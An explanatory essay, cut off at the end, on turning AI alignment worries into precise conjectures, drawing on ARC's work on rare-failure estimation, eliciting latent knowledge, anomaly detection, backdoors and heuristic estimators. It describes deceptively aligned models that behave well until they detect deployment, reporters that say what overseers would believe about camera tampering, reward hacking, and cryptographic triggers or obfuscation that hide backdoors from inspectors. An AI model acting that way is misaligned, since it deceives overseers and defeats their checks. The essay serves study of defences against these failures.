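# Stating Conceptual Alignment Questions as Precise Mathematical Conjectures

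## From an informal worry to a statement that can be proved or refuted

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most worries in the field are stated only in ordinary prose, such as the worry that a system might hide what it knows, or might behave well only as long as it expects inspection. Some researchers try to rewrite these worries as mathematical statements that a person or an AI system could prove or refute. A proof can settle a question that people would otherwise argue about for years, but only if the mathematical statement still captures the original worry.

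Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. Its researchers work mainly on theory, and they are dissatisfied with any algorithm if they can see a plausible way it would eventually fail.

### One worry in symbols

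A behaviour too rare to appear in pre-release tests can still appear once the model is in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. Milder rare failures are also easy to produce. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, and to 74.0% at least once when it answered each 10,000 times.

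The notation for the catastrophic version comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which uses an imaginary AI engineering assistant as its example. The model is a function M that takes a project description x and returns a suggested action M(x). (If the model picks its words at random, x can include the random numbers.) Inputs come from a distribution D, which sets how likely each project description is. A detector C takes an action and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, and does not apply it to a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

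The failure probability is then

p = P[C(M(x)) = 1] = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Here P stands for probability and E for expected value, the average over D. The two are equal because the average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones.

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from D and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because for any larger p the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. Medical researchers use the same bound for drug trials, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* presents it with the caution that one cannot conclude a drug does not cause an adverse effect just because none was observed.

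A million clean tests therefore still leave room for a failure rate of about 3 in a million, or up to 3,000 expected failures over a billion uses. The true number may well be zero, but a million tests are not enough to show that. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the testers would need about three billion clean tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) face the same limit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they replay real conversations using an unreleased OpenAI model. They note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, its chance of appearing is under 10%.

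### Where the symbols and the worry come apart

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same distribution D as real use, but ordinary tests are not. Williams and colleagues used a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real traffic. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. If a model never fails on inputs this easy to recognise, that bounds its failure rate only on inputs of that kind. The gap is much smaller for replayed conversations, which the detector labelled as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

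The mismatch matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D contains no input that convincingly comes from 2032, then p can be exactly zero for this model even though it could still misbehave when that year arrives.

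ARC's partial answer is that a deceptive model will probably misclassify a test as real use occasionally, which raises its p above that of an honest model, though perhaps only to one in a trillion. Sampling would never detect a difference that small, but a better estimation method might. ARC concedes that this answer fails when the model has information about one particular future input that the testers cannot construct.

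Fidelity here means how well a formal statement captures the informal worry behind it. It is not a mathematical property. No theorem about p can establish that D resembles the world in which people will use the model, so someone has to judge that separately.

### Four kinds of product

People use the word "formalisation" for several different things, one of which is a definition. The equation for p is a definition, so it is neither true nor false, though it may be useful or useless.

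Another is an open problem given by a list of requirements. The detector C is a good example, because the equation for p relies on it and nobody has one. ARC requires that C have a reasonable chance of catching everything people would consider a catastrophe, and that some useful model M almost never trigger it. Without the first requirement, a detector that always outputs 0 would qualify, and without the second, so would one that always outputs 1. Either detector would trivialise the problem, which means satisfying the formal wording (or, in other cases, refuting it) in a way that reveals nothing about the original worry.

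ARC's default design for C is a weaker, trusted AI system that has extra time to examine each action and can question the stronger model about it. The design fails if the stronger model finds a catastrophic action that the weaker one cannot recognise. Researchers can solve or abandon a problem like this, but they cannot prove or refute it. Because the requirements include words like "reasonable" and "useful", researchers may also disagree about whether a proposal has solved it.

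A semi-formal statement makes a claim in mathematical notation but leaves at least one term undefined. One example is the matching sampling principle from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which its author describes as semi-formal. It says roughly that an algorithm can estimate quantities like p from a network's structure at least as well as by sampling. *Competing with sampling* requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic" but adds that ARC has no formal definition of the word. If someone exhibits such an algorithm, others can therefore always object that it is not really mechanistic.

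Every term in a formal conjecture is defined, so the conjecture is either true or false, even if nobody knows which. ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits is one example. A much simpler one, in the notation above, is that C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x, where M is a fixed model that takes 100-bit inputs and C is a fixed detector. In principle, a computer could settle this by trying all of the roughly 10³⁰ inputs.

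Some worries are still informal. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the hope of flagging inputs on which a model's output looks good but arises from a different mechanism than in training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined conjecture. A conjecture can also be well formed without being worth having.

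### "For all" and "there exists"

Most of the conjectures in this field stack several phrases of the form "for all" and "there exists", and the order of the phrases carries much of the meaning. Take models with 100-bit inputs again, and let a test suite be any set of inputs that leaves at least one input out. Compare two claims:

- For every test suite there exists a model that passes it and still fails somewhere.
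- There exists a model that fails somewhere and passes every test suite.

The claim that starts with the suite is true, because for any suite we can pick an input outside it and build a model that fails only on that input. The claim that starts with the model is false, because the model fails on some input x, and the suite containing only x exposes it. The order matters because whatever comes later in such a sentence may depend on what came earlier. When the model comes first, it can't be chosen to fit the suite, so it would have to pass every suite.

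Putting the quantifiers in the wrong order can also make a statement worthless. "For every network there exists a fast algorithm that outputs its failure probability" is trivially true, though it sounds like a major result. Each network has some failure probability, and the algorithm can just print that number. We don't need to know the number, because the algorithm only has to exist. A useful conjecture would say that there exists one fast algorithm that outputs the failure probability of every network.

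Cryptographers ran into this problem when they tried to define a good hash function. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a collision is a pair of inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, but for a good hash function nobody can find one. The obvious definition, that no efficient program outputs a collision, rules out every hash function. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that there is always an efficient program that prints a collision stored inside it, even if no human can write that program down.

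The standard fix replaces the single function with a large family of functions and uses a random key to select one after the attacker has chosen the program, so a collision stored in the program is of little use. This makes the definition somewhat less faithful to practice, because the hash functions in common use have no key. Rogaway's paper proposes a way to do without one. ARC's first wording of the matching sampling principle had a flaw similar to the stored collision, because the algorithm receives an explanation of the network, and that explanation could contain the answer.

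### The vocabulary of hard problems

The terms for stating what an algorithm can or cannot do efficiently come from complexity theory. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, without loops, that takes bits as input and produces bits as output. A neural network that runs on a digital computer, at fixed precision and with inputs of fixed length, is equivalent to a large Boolean circuit, and so are the model and the detector joined together.

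An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial time as the line between feasible and infeasible computation. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one.

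One failing input proves that a model can fail, so the question "Can this model fail?" is in NP and its complement, "Is this model free of failures?", is in coNP. A model that never fails may have no comparably short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP, and NP from coNP, but nobody has proved either. Estimating p accurately is at least as hard as any problem in NP, as ARC acknowledges, so there is probably no estimator that is fast and accurate for every possible network.

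That is a worst-case result, which concerns the hardest instance anyone could pick. Average-case results concern an instance drawn at random, and the two can differ sharply. ARC illustrates the point with logical formulas such as

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Of the 32 ways to set the five variables to true or false, 20 make the formula true, a share of 0.625. We can estimate this share by treating the brackets as independent and multiplying their individual chances of being true, 7/8 each, which gives about 0.67. This estimate is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas, but it can be badly wrong for a carefully chosen one. For example, if a formula contains all eight possible brackets on the same three variables, no setting makes it true, yet the estimate is still 0.34. A trained network is chosen in the same sense, because training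 selected its weights.

Cryptography offers ways to hide things in a chosen object. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, though nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, a model could store a value y and misbehave only on an input x with f(x) = y. An inspector could read y from the weights and still never find x. ARC mentions that a deceptive model might pick as its trigger a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day.

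Indistinguishability obfuscation goes further and scrambles the whole program. It rewrites circuits without changing what they compute, so that if two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no polynomial-time observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) overview describes this more loosely, as the observer learning nothing beyond the program's input-output behaviour. That is a stronger property, which cryptographers have proved unattainable in general. The overview still concludes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

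## Eliciting latent knowledge: a worry that still lacks a formal conjecture

ARC's design for the detector C fails if only the stronger model can recognise a catastrophe. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for ARC, and much of ARC's later work grew out of it.

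### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake therefore gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe.

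To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somehow. So the developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

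Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. In a simplified version, let z = 1 if the diamond is in the vault and v = 1 if the video shows it there. In every training example z = v, so a reporter that outputs z and a reporter that outputs v both get a perfect score, no matter how many examples of the same kind are added.

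The argument for worrying goes like this:

1. The predictor represents facts, such as tampering, that the video does not show.
2. People can label reliably only the cases they understand.
3. In those cases the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so they fit the training data equally well.
4. Nothing else in the training procedure is guaranteed to favour the direct translator.
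5. When tampering fools people, the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

So the training may produce a reporter that fails in the cases it was meant for, and the search for plans that look good would again reward tampering.

Premise 3 is generous to the developers. If people mislabel even a few examples in a predictable way, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and fits the data better than the direct translator does. Optimists dispute premise 4 because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, so reading off the answer may be the easiest thing for a network to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible and don't claim to know which reporter training would produce. They want a method that works regardless, because one that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

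### Proposals and counterexamples

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. This world must be consistent, but it need not be likely. If the builder cannot refute the counterexample, they drop the strategy and start again.

Most of the breaker's stories assume that the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, together with their probabilities. No real neural network is this tidy, but the breaker may still assume it, because a strategy that works in every case must also work in this one.

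One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but the operator knows the truth and can supply the right label. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore loses points. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons more carefully than any real observer, but still only with human concepts. It checks all hundred weaknesses and gets a perfect score, but fails later when the AI system uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

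Since better labels did not solve the problem, the builder can try penalising reporters for how they work, for example for their complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a complexity penalty should favour the translator. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the predictor can be as large as we like. If the predictor represents the world as fundamental fields, the dictionary has to define "diamond" by way of atoms, molecules and solid objects. With a large enough predictor, the dictionary becomes longer than the model of human reasoning.

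The builder also proposes a subtler penalty for reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute the theft before it can compute a video of the aftermath, so the direct translator can answer early, while the human simulator seems to have to wait for the video. The breaker replies with a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops at the first argument for "safe" or "will look safe" therefore answers sooner than an honest one.

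ARC also held a contest for new proposals. One entry, described in ARC's *ELK prize results*, considers two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could meet this requirement trivially by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden fact.

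The builder-breaker game did not establish that ELK is impossible. For instance, the counterexample to penalising computation time works only if the human simulator's reasoning takes little computation, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could make it take a lot. Christiano put the chance of finding a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### What "knows" would have to mean

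Under the 2021 report's problem statement, a solution must take a model and its training procedure and produce a modified model that can also answer questions. The new model must run about as fast as the original, take about as much computation to train, and do about as well at the original task. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

Only that last requirement lacks a definition, and Christiano and colleagues offer signs of knowledge instead. For example, some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question, and that feature should improve the model's predictions. They expect a formal definition only after somebody has solved the problem, and until then they rely on human judgment. ELK, like the detector C, is therefore an open problem given by a list of requirements.

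They defend this by pointing out that every known proposal fails in a clear case, where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. But unclear cases are easy to find. Suppose an AI system explains flu by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would want a "yes" if the illness spread in the usual way, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. They would want a "no" if somebody poisoned the guests. The system has no concept of miasma, so the right answer depends on how its concepts correspond to human ones. They call finding that correspondence ontology identification and regard it as a central part of ELK.

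Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, do define every term. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show causal dependence, some variables are an agent's decisions and one is the reward. One diagram describes the true environment and another describes the agent's beliefs. The agent observes some values o and answers a question about a variable Y. Its answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. The answer is honest if, for every possible value y′,

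P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o),

where P_A is probability according to the agent's beliefs. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is still honest when a linesman misleads him, though his call is false.

During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An agent that always says what the evaluator would believe is an evaluation simulator, the counterpart of the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution considered. They prove two theorems about such agents:

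- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. (This one holds for almost all environments of a simple kind, in which the agent's answer affects only its reward.)
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

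The proof of the second theorem is short. On the training distributions, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes earn the same rewards. An agent that always says what the evaluator believes is therefore optimal throughout training. An indifferent strategy may output any agent that is optimal throughout training, including this one.

This is a precise version of premises 3 to 5, but assuming indifference means assuming most of the conclusion. The penalties in the 2021 report were attempts to avoid indifference. They cannot be stated in this framework, which treats an agent only as a rule that assigns behaviour to each distribution, with no weights, running time or intermediate calculations. The theorem rules out strategies that look only at behaviour but, despite the paper's title, leaves ELK itself open.

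The definition of honesty also avoids the hardest part of defining "knows" by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the miasma case cannot arise. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what would count as an honest answer about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model of the world. They also show that when a capable enough agent's observations determine the answer, the agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. In those cases, a theorem can be stated in terms of truth without specifying which part of a network is a belief.

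### From knowledge to reasons

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which uses the vault example to consider how to tell whether the predictor is forecasting that the diamond will stay or that someone will tamper with the cameras. The plan is to collect trusted examples without tampering and find an explanation π of why the predicted video shows a diamond in them. For a new input, one tests whether π still explains the diamond on the screen. If the diamond appears for some other reason, the system raises an alarm.

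This is mechanistic anomaly detection applied to ELK. It doesn't require finding the predictor's concept of a diamond or translating it into English, because the alarm only compares the model's computation on a new input with its computation on earlier ones. It also avoids defining "knows", but it relies on the phrase "for the same reason", which is undefined too.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* breaks the plan into three steps: define an explanation formally, find specific enough explanations of important behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour is "because of" a given explanation. To define explanations, ARC turned to heuristic arguments, chains of reasoning that yield an estimate rather than a proof and can be revised when new considerations appear. An algorithm called a heuristic estimator would take an argument π as input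 and return the estimate. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the hope that formalising such reasoning would make it possible to define a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

One candidate definition calls an input anomalous if some explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on the trusted examples but not on the new input. If a list of the trusted examples and their outputs counts as an explanation, every new input is anomalous. Another candidate calls an input anomalous only if every explanation of the trusted examples fails on it. If a complete record of how the model computes its output counts as an explanation, no input is anomalous, because that explanation never fails. A useful definition would have to exclude explanations that are too narrow or too broad, without relying on somebody's sense of what a normal reason is.

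Number theory has a case where we can tell the two reasons apart exactly. If n is prime and does not divide the whole number a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. A quick test for primes checks this for a few values of a. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is not prime, yet it passes for every a that shares no prime factor with it. It passes for a different reason than primes do, namely that 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

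The intermediate steps show that 561 is not prime. If we compute 2⁵⁶⁰ by repeated squaring, we find that 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves remainder 1. So the same calculation that gives the "prime" result also contains evidence that something other than primality produced it. Mathematicians found this stronger test by thinking about primes. The Alignment Research Center asks whether a general procedure could mechanically turn the weaker test into the stronger one.

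### Finding the explanations

ARC regarded the search for explanations as the main technical risk. It hoped at first that an explanation would be no larger than the model it explains. For example, 175 billion parameters might be enough to explain why GPT-3, a language model of that size, treats "happy" and "smile" as related. An explanation that long would be unreadable, but no one would need to read it. A computer could search for it while training the model, using about as much compute as the training itself.

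The claim about size is false in general. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules that fit in perhaps 200 bits, yet the explanation of some regularity in it might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that such a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance in the grid, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it. The revised hope is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

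ARC put this hope next to a more basic one. "Tractability of explanation" is the claim that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to separate good actions from tampering. "Tractability of discrimination" is the claim that we can efficiently find any procedure that separates them. If the claim about discrimination is false, even perfect labels for every training case would not produce an honest reporter, and it would be misleading to say that the model knows about the tampering, because no efficient procedure could extract that fact. ARC had no strong argument for either claim in the worst case and no convincing counterexample. Both claims are informal, since "specific enough" has no definition. The conjecture about reversible circuits is an attempt to isolate a further question, which is whether an explanation always exists.

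Researchers can still build anomaly detectors without a definition. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested a range of them on models that had learned to give wrong answers when the prompt contained a particular cue. The detectors flagged inputs whose internal activity differed substantially from that seen in training. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. This result provides little evidence about whether ARC's idea is sound, because these detectors measure statistical difference without identifying reasons. It suggests, however, that unusual internal activity is a poor proxy for an unusual reason.

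Safe distillation is a variant for cases where developers can formally specify what they want to know. Suppose a slow program g computes the right answer, and the developers have trained a fast model f to match it. They look for an explanation of why the error (f(x) − g(x))² is small on the training inputs. On a new input, they check whether this explanation still predicts a small error, without running g. Because g defines the correct answer exactly, nobody needs to decide what a "normal" output is. But "explanation" is still undefined, and nobody can write g for a question like whether a diamond is really in a vault.

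### Backdoors: a neighbouring question with theorems

ARC did prove theorems about a related problem, backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a special input, called the trigger. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that ARC studied them because current training methods optimise average performance and give few guarantees about the worst case, which leaves room for deceptive alignment.

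ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class F of functions that take a string of bits and output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a function f in F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a second function f* in F. It must give a different output from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
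4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The class F is defendable if some defender wins with probability as close to 1 as we like, provided ε is small enough. It is efficiently defendable if that defender runs in polynomial time and ε only needs to be polynomially small.

Anyone who can learn the functions in F from examples can also defend F. The defender draws, say, 1,000 inputs from D, labels them with the function it received, and trains a new function on the labels. It raises an alarm whenever the new function and the received function disagree on the input in question. If ε is one in a million, the chance that f and f* disagree on any of the 1,000 inputs is at most 0.1%, so training almost certainly gives the same result as if the labels had come from the clean function f. Suppose the new function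 is wrong on 1% of inputs. Because the trigger is random, the new function will probably agree with f on x*, and so disagree with f*. This defence would fail if the attacker could pick the trigger, because the attacker could look for an input that the new function gets wrong.

The paper shows that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning. Both depend on the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. When computing power is limited, every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, but some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable.

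Small decision trees are a natural example of the gap. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf d questions deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of them. The trees f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. At least one of x*'s two leaves must therefore be very deep. A random input rarely lands in a very deep leaf of a small tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f*. The defender only has to run the tree on the input and raise an alarm if it ends up unusually deep. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for learning such trees from random examples, but this defence takes hardly longer than running the tree. It checks how the tree reached its output, which is the kind of thing mechanistic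 anomaly detection is supposed to do for neural networks.

The method does not extend to Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are not efficiently defendable under standard cryptographic assumptions, including that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The attacker can scramble f* so that the defender cannot find where it differs from f. Since neural networks are equivalent to large circuits, no efficient defence works for every network.

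Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that these results bear on deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. The analogy looks weak in several places. The trigger in the game is random, but a deceptive model would respond to any signs of real use it could recognise, and those could be present in most inputs after release. The game also assumes a clean function f that agrees with f* almost everywhere, while a trained network may have no such counterpart. In other ways, the game is harder for the defender than reality. The defender sees only the finished function, whereas developers can watch a network throughout training, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to obscure a network's workings as well as a cryptographer could.

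The theorems were possible because the game defines a backdoor by outputs alone, as a difference between the answers f* and f give on x*. That kind of definition doesn't work for a diamond that appears on the screen for the wrong reason, because the output is the same as when it appears for the right reason.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He thinks a working version would solve deceptive alignment and also reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. But he lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, and he says he cannot begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but for now they have mostly set it aside because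 they first need to understand why a model gets a low loss at all.

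## Heuristic estimators: an open problem given by a list of requirements

ARC's plans for detecting anomalies and estimating rare failures both rely on heuristic arguments. Mathematicians often use such arguments but judge them by intuition. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a computer program could judge them instead.

They start from a default guess. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate

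E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

The two sides differ by the covariance of X and Y, so guessing that they are equal means guessing that the covariance is zero. Without further information, there is no reason to guess a positive value over a negative one. This is the presumption of independence, and it holds until an argument shows that X and Y are correlated.

### Counting twin primes

A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To estimate how many such pairs lie below one million, start from the fact that a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. (The simpler formula N/(ln N)², which Christiano and colleagues use, treats every number as if it were as large as N and gives about 5,240.)

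The two events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of its size. That raises the estimate to about 12,500. For neither number to be divisible by 3, x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. This happens a third of the time, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so multiplying by the ratio, 3/4, lowers the estimate to about 9,370. The same correction for 5 gives about 8,780, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to about 8,250, compared with the true count of 8,169.

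Each of these steps revised the original argument by replacing one presumption of independence with a calculation and keeping the rest. The remaining gap of about 80 pairs needs no explanation, since a count of 8,250 independent rare events would typically differ from its expected value by about 90. But the first correction, although valid, made the estimate worse, moving it from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high.

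A revision can also overturn the conclusion. For prime pairs of the form (x, x + 1), the naive argument again predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is (2, 3). The probability in a heuristic argument accounts for random variation but not for the chance that someone has overlooked a relevant fact.

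The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a subtler case. By the naive estimate, it almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

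Such reversals seem to be unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, though very sparse. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard nobody can check how easy it would be to argue just as convincingly for a false statement.

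### Six requirements

A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, then outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formal expression X for a real number, together with a set of heuristic arguments, and outputs an estimate G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). It always outputs a number, even when the set is empty. It has to combine the arguments, because any of them may undermine another, but it doesn't have to find them.

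Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definition with a deliberately bad example, the midpoint estimator. Its arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds on X, and it returns the point halfway between the tightest bounds. A good estimator should have six properties:

- If X is simply a number c, the estimate is c. An estimator that shrank every figure by 10% out of caution would fail, because it would return 1.8 for the number 2.
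- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y) for the same arguments. The midpoint estimator fails. If A and B are each 0 or 1, it gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are present. An estimator that returned a negative number for the average of a square would fail.
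- Irrelevant arguments change nothing. An estimator would fail if its count of twin primes moved after it read a calculation about billiard balls.
- Order and repetition don't matter. An estimator that averaged the figures its arguments recommend would fail, because repeating an argument three times would triple its weight.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY) = G(X)G(Y). The midpoint estimator fails again. It gives 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and also 1/2 for AB, where the answer should be 1/4.

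Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they don't claim that the six would be enough. The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think", so the statement "There exists an efficient estimator with all six properties" is semi-formal. Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. The parity step in the twin-prime example would violate that requirement.

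The definition also admits programs that ARC does not want, such as one that runs a circuit on random inputs and averages the results. Sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². It also gives the same answer when the circuit is scrambled beyond recognition without changing its outputs, so it can't explain the answer. Christiano and colleagues want "deductive" estimators, which work forward from the circuit's structure, but they have no definition of the word. Banning randomness would not help, because a program can sample at fixed inputs that look random.

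### Valid and spurious arguments

The main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments from independence that seem valid to mathematicians and rejects spurious ones. To make this testable, Christiano and colleagues collect examples, each with a quantity X, an informal argument and the value μ that it supports. The estimator passes an example if

there exists a formal version π of the argument such that, for every set of arguments containing π, the estimate of X is close to μ.

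The order of the quantifiers makes this demanding. Someone has to write π before seeing the rest of the set, so π must still work no matter what misleading arguments others add.

The test uses only examples where a large revision would astonish experts, so it doesn't need to define "spurious". One example is SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs. Treating its outputs as random gives a probability of about 63% that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. For a single random input, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and any argument that raised it to 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis. If an estimator made that revision, it would most likely be because it had accepted a bad argument.

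A programmer could make an estimator pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers in it. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private set of examples for evaluation. They also point out that a reasonable-looking rule can easily go wrong. Number theorists often replace the primes with a random set of the same density, then correct for known facts such as parity. But a rule that lets someone prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property would allow any conclusion.

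### Estimates that travel through a circuit

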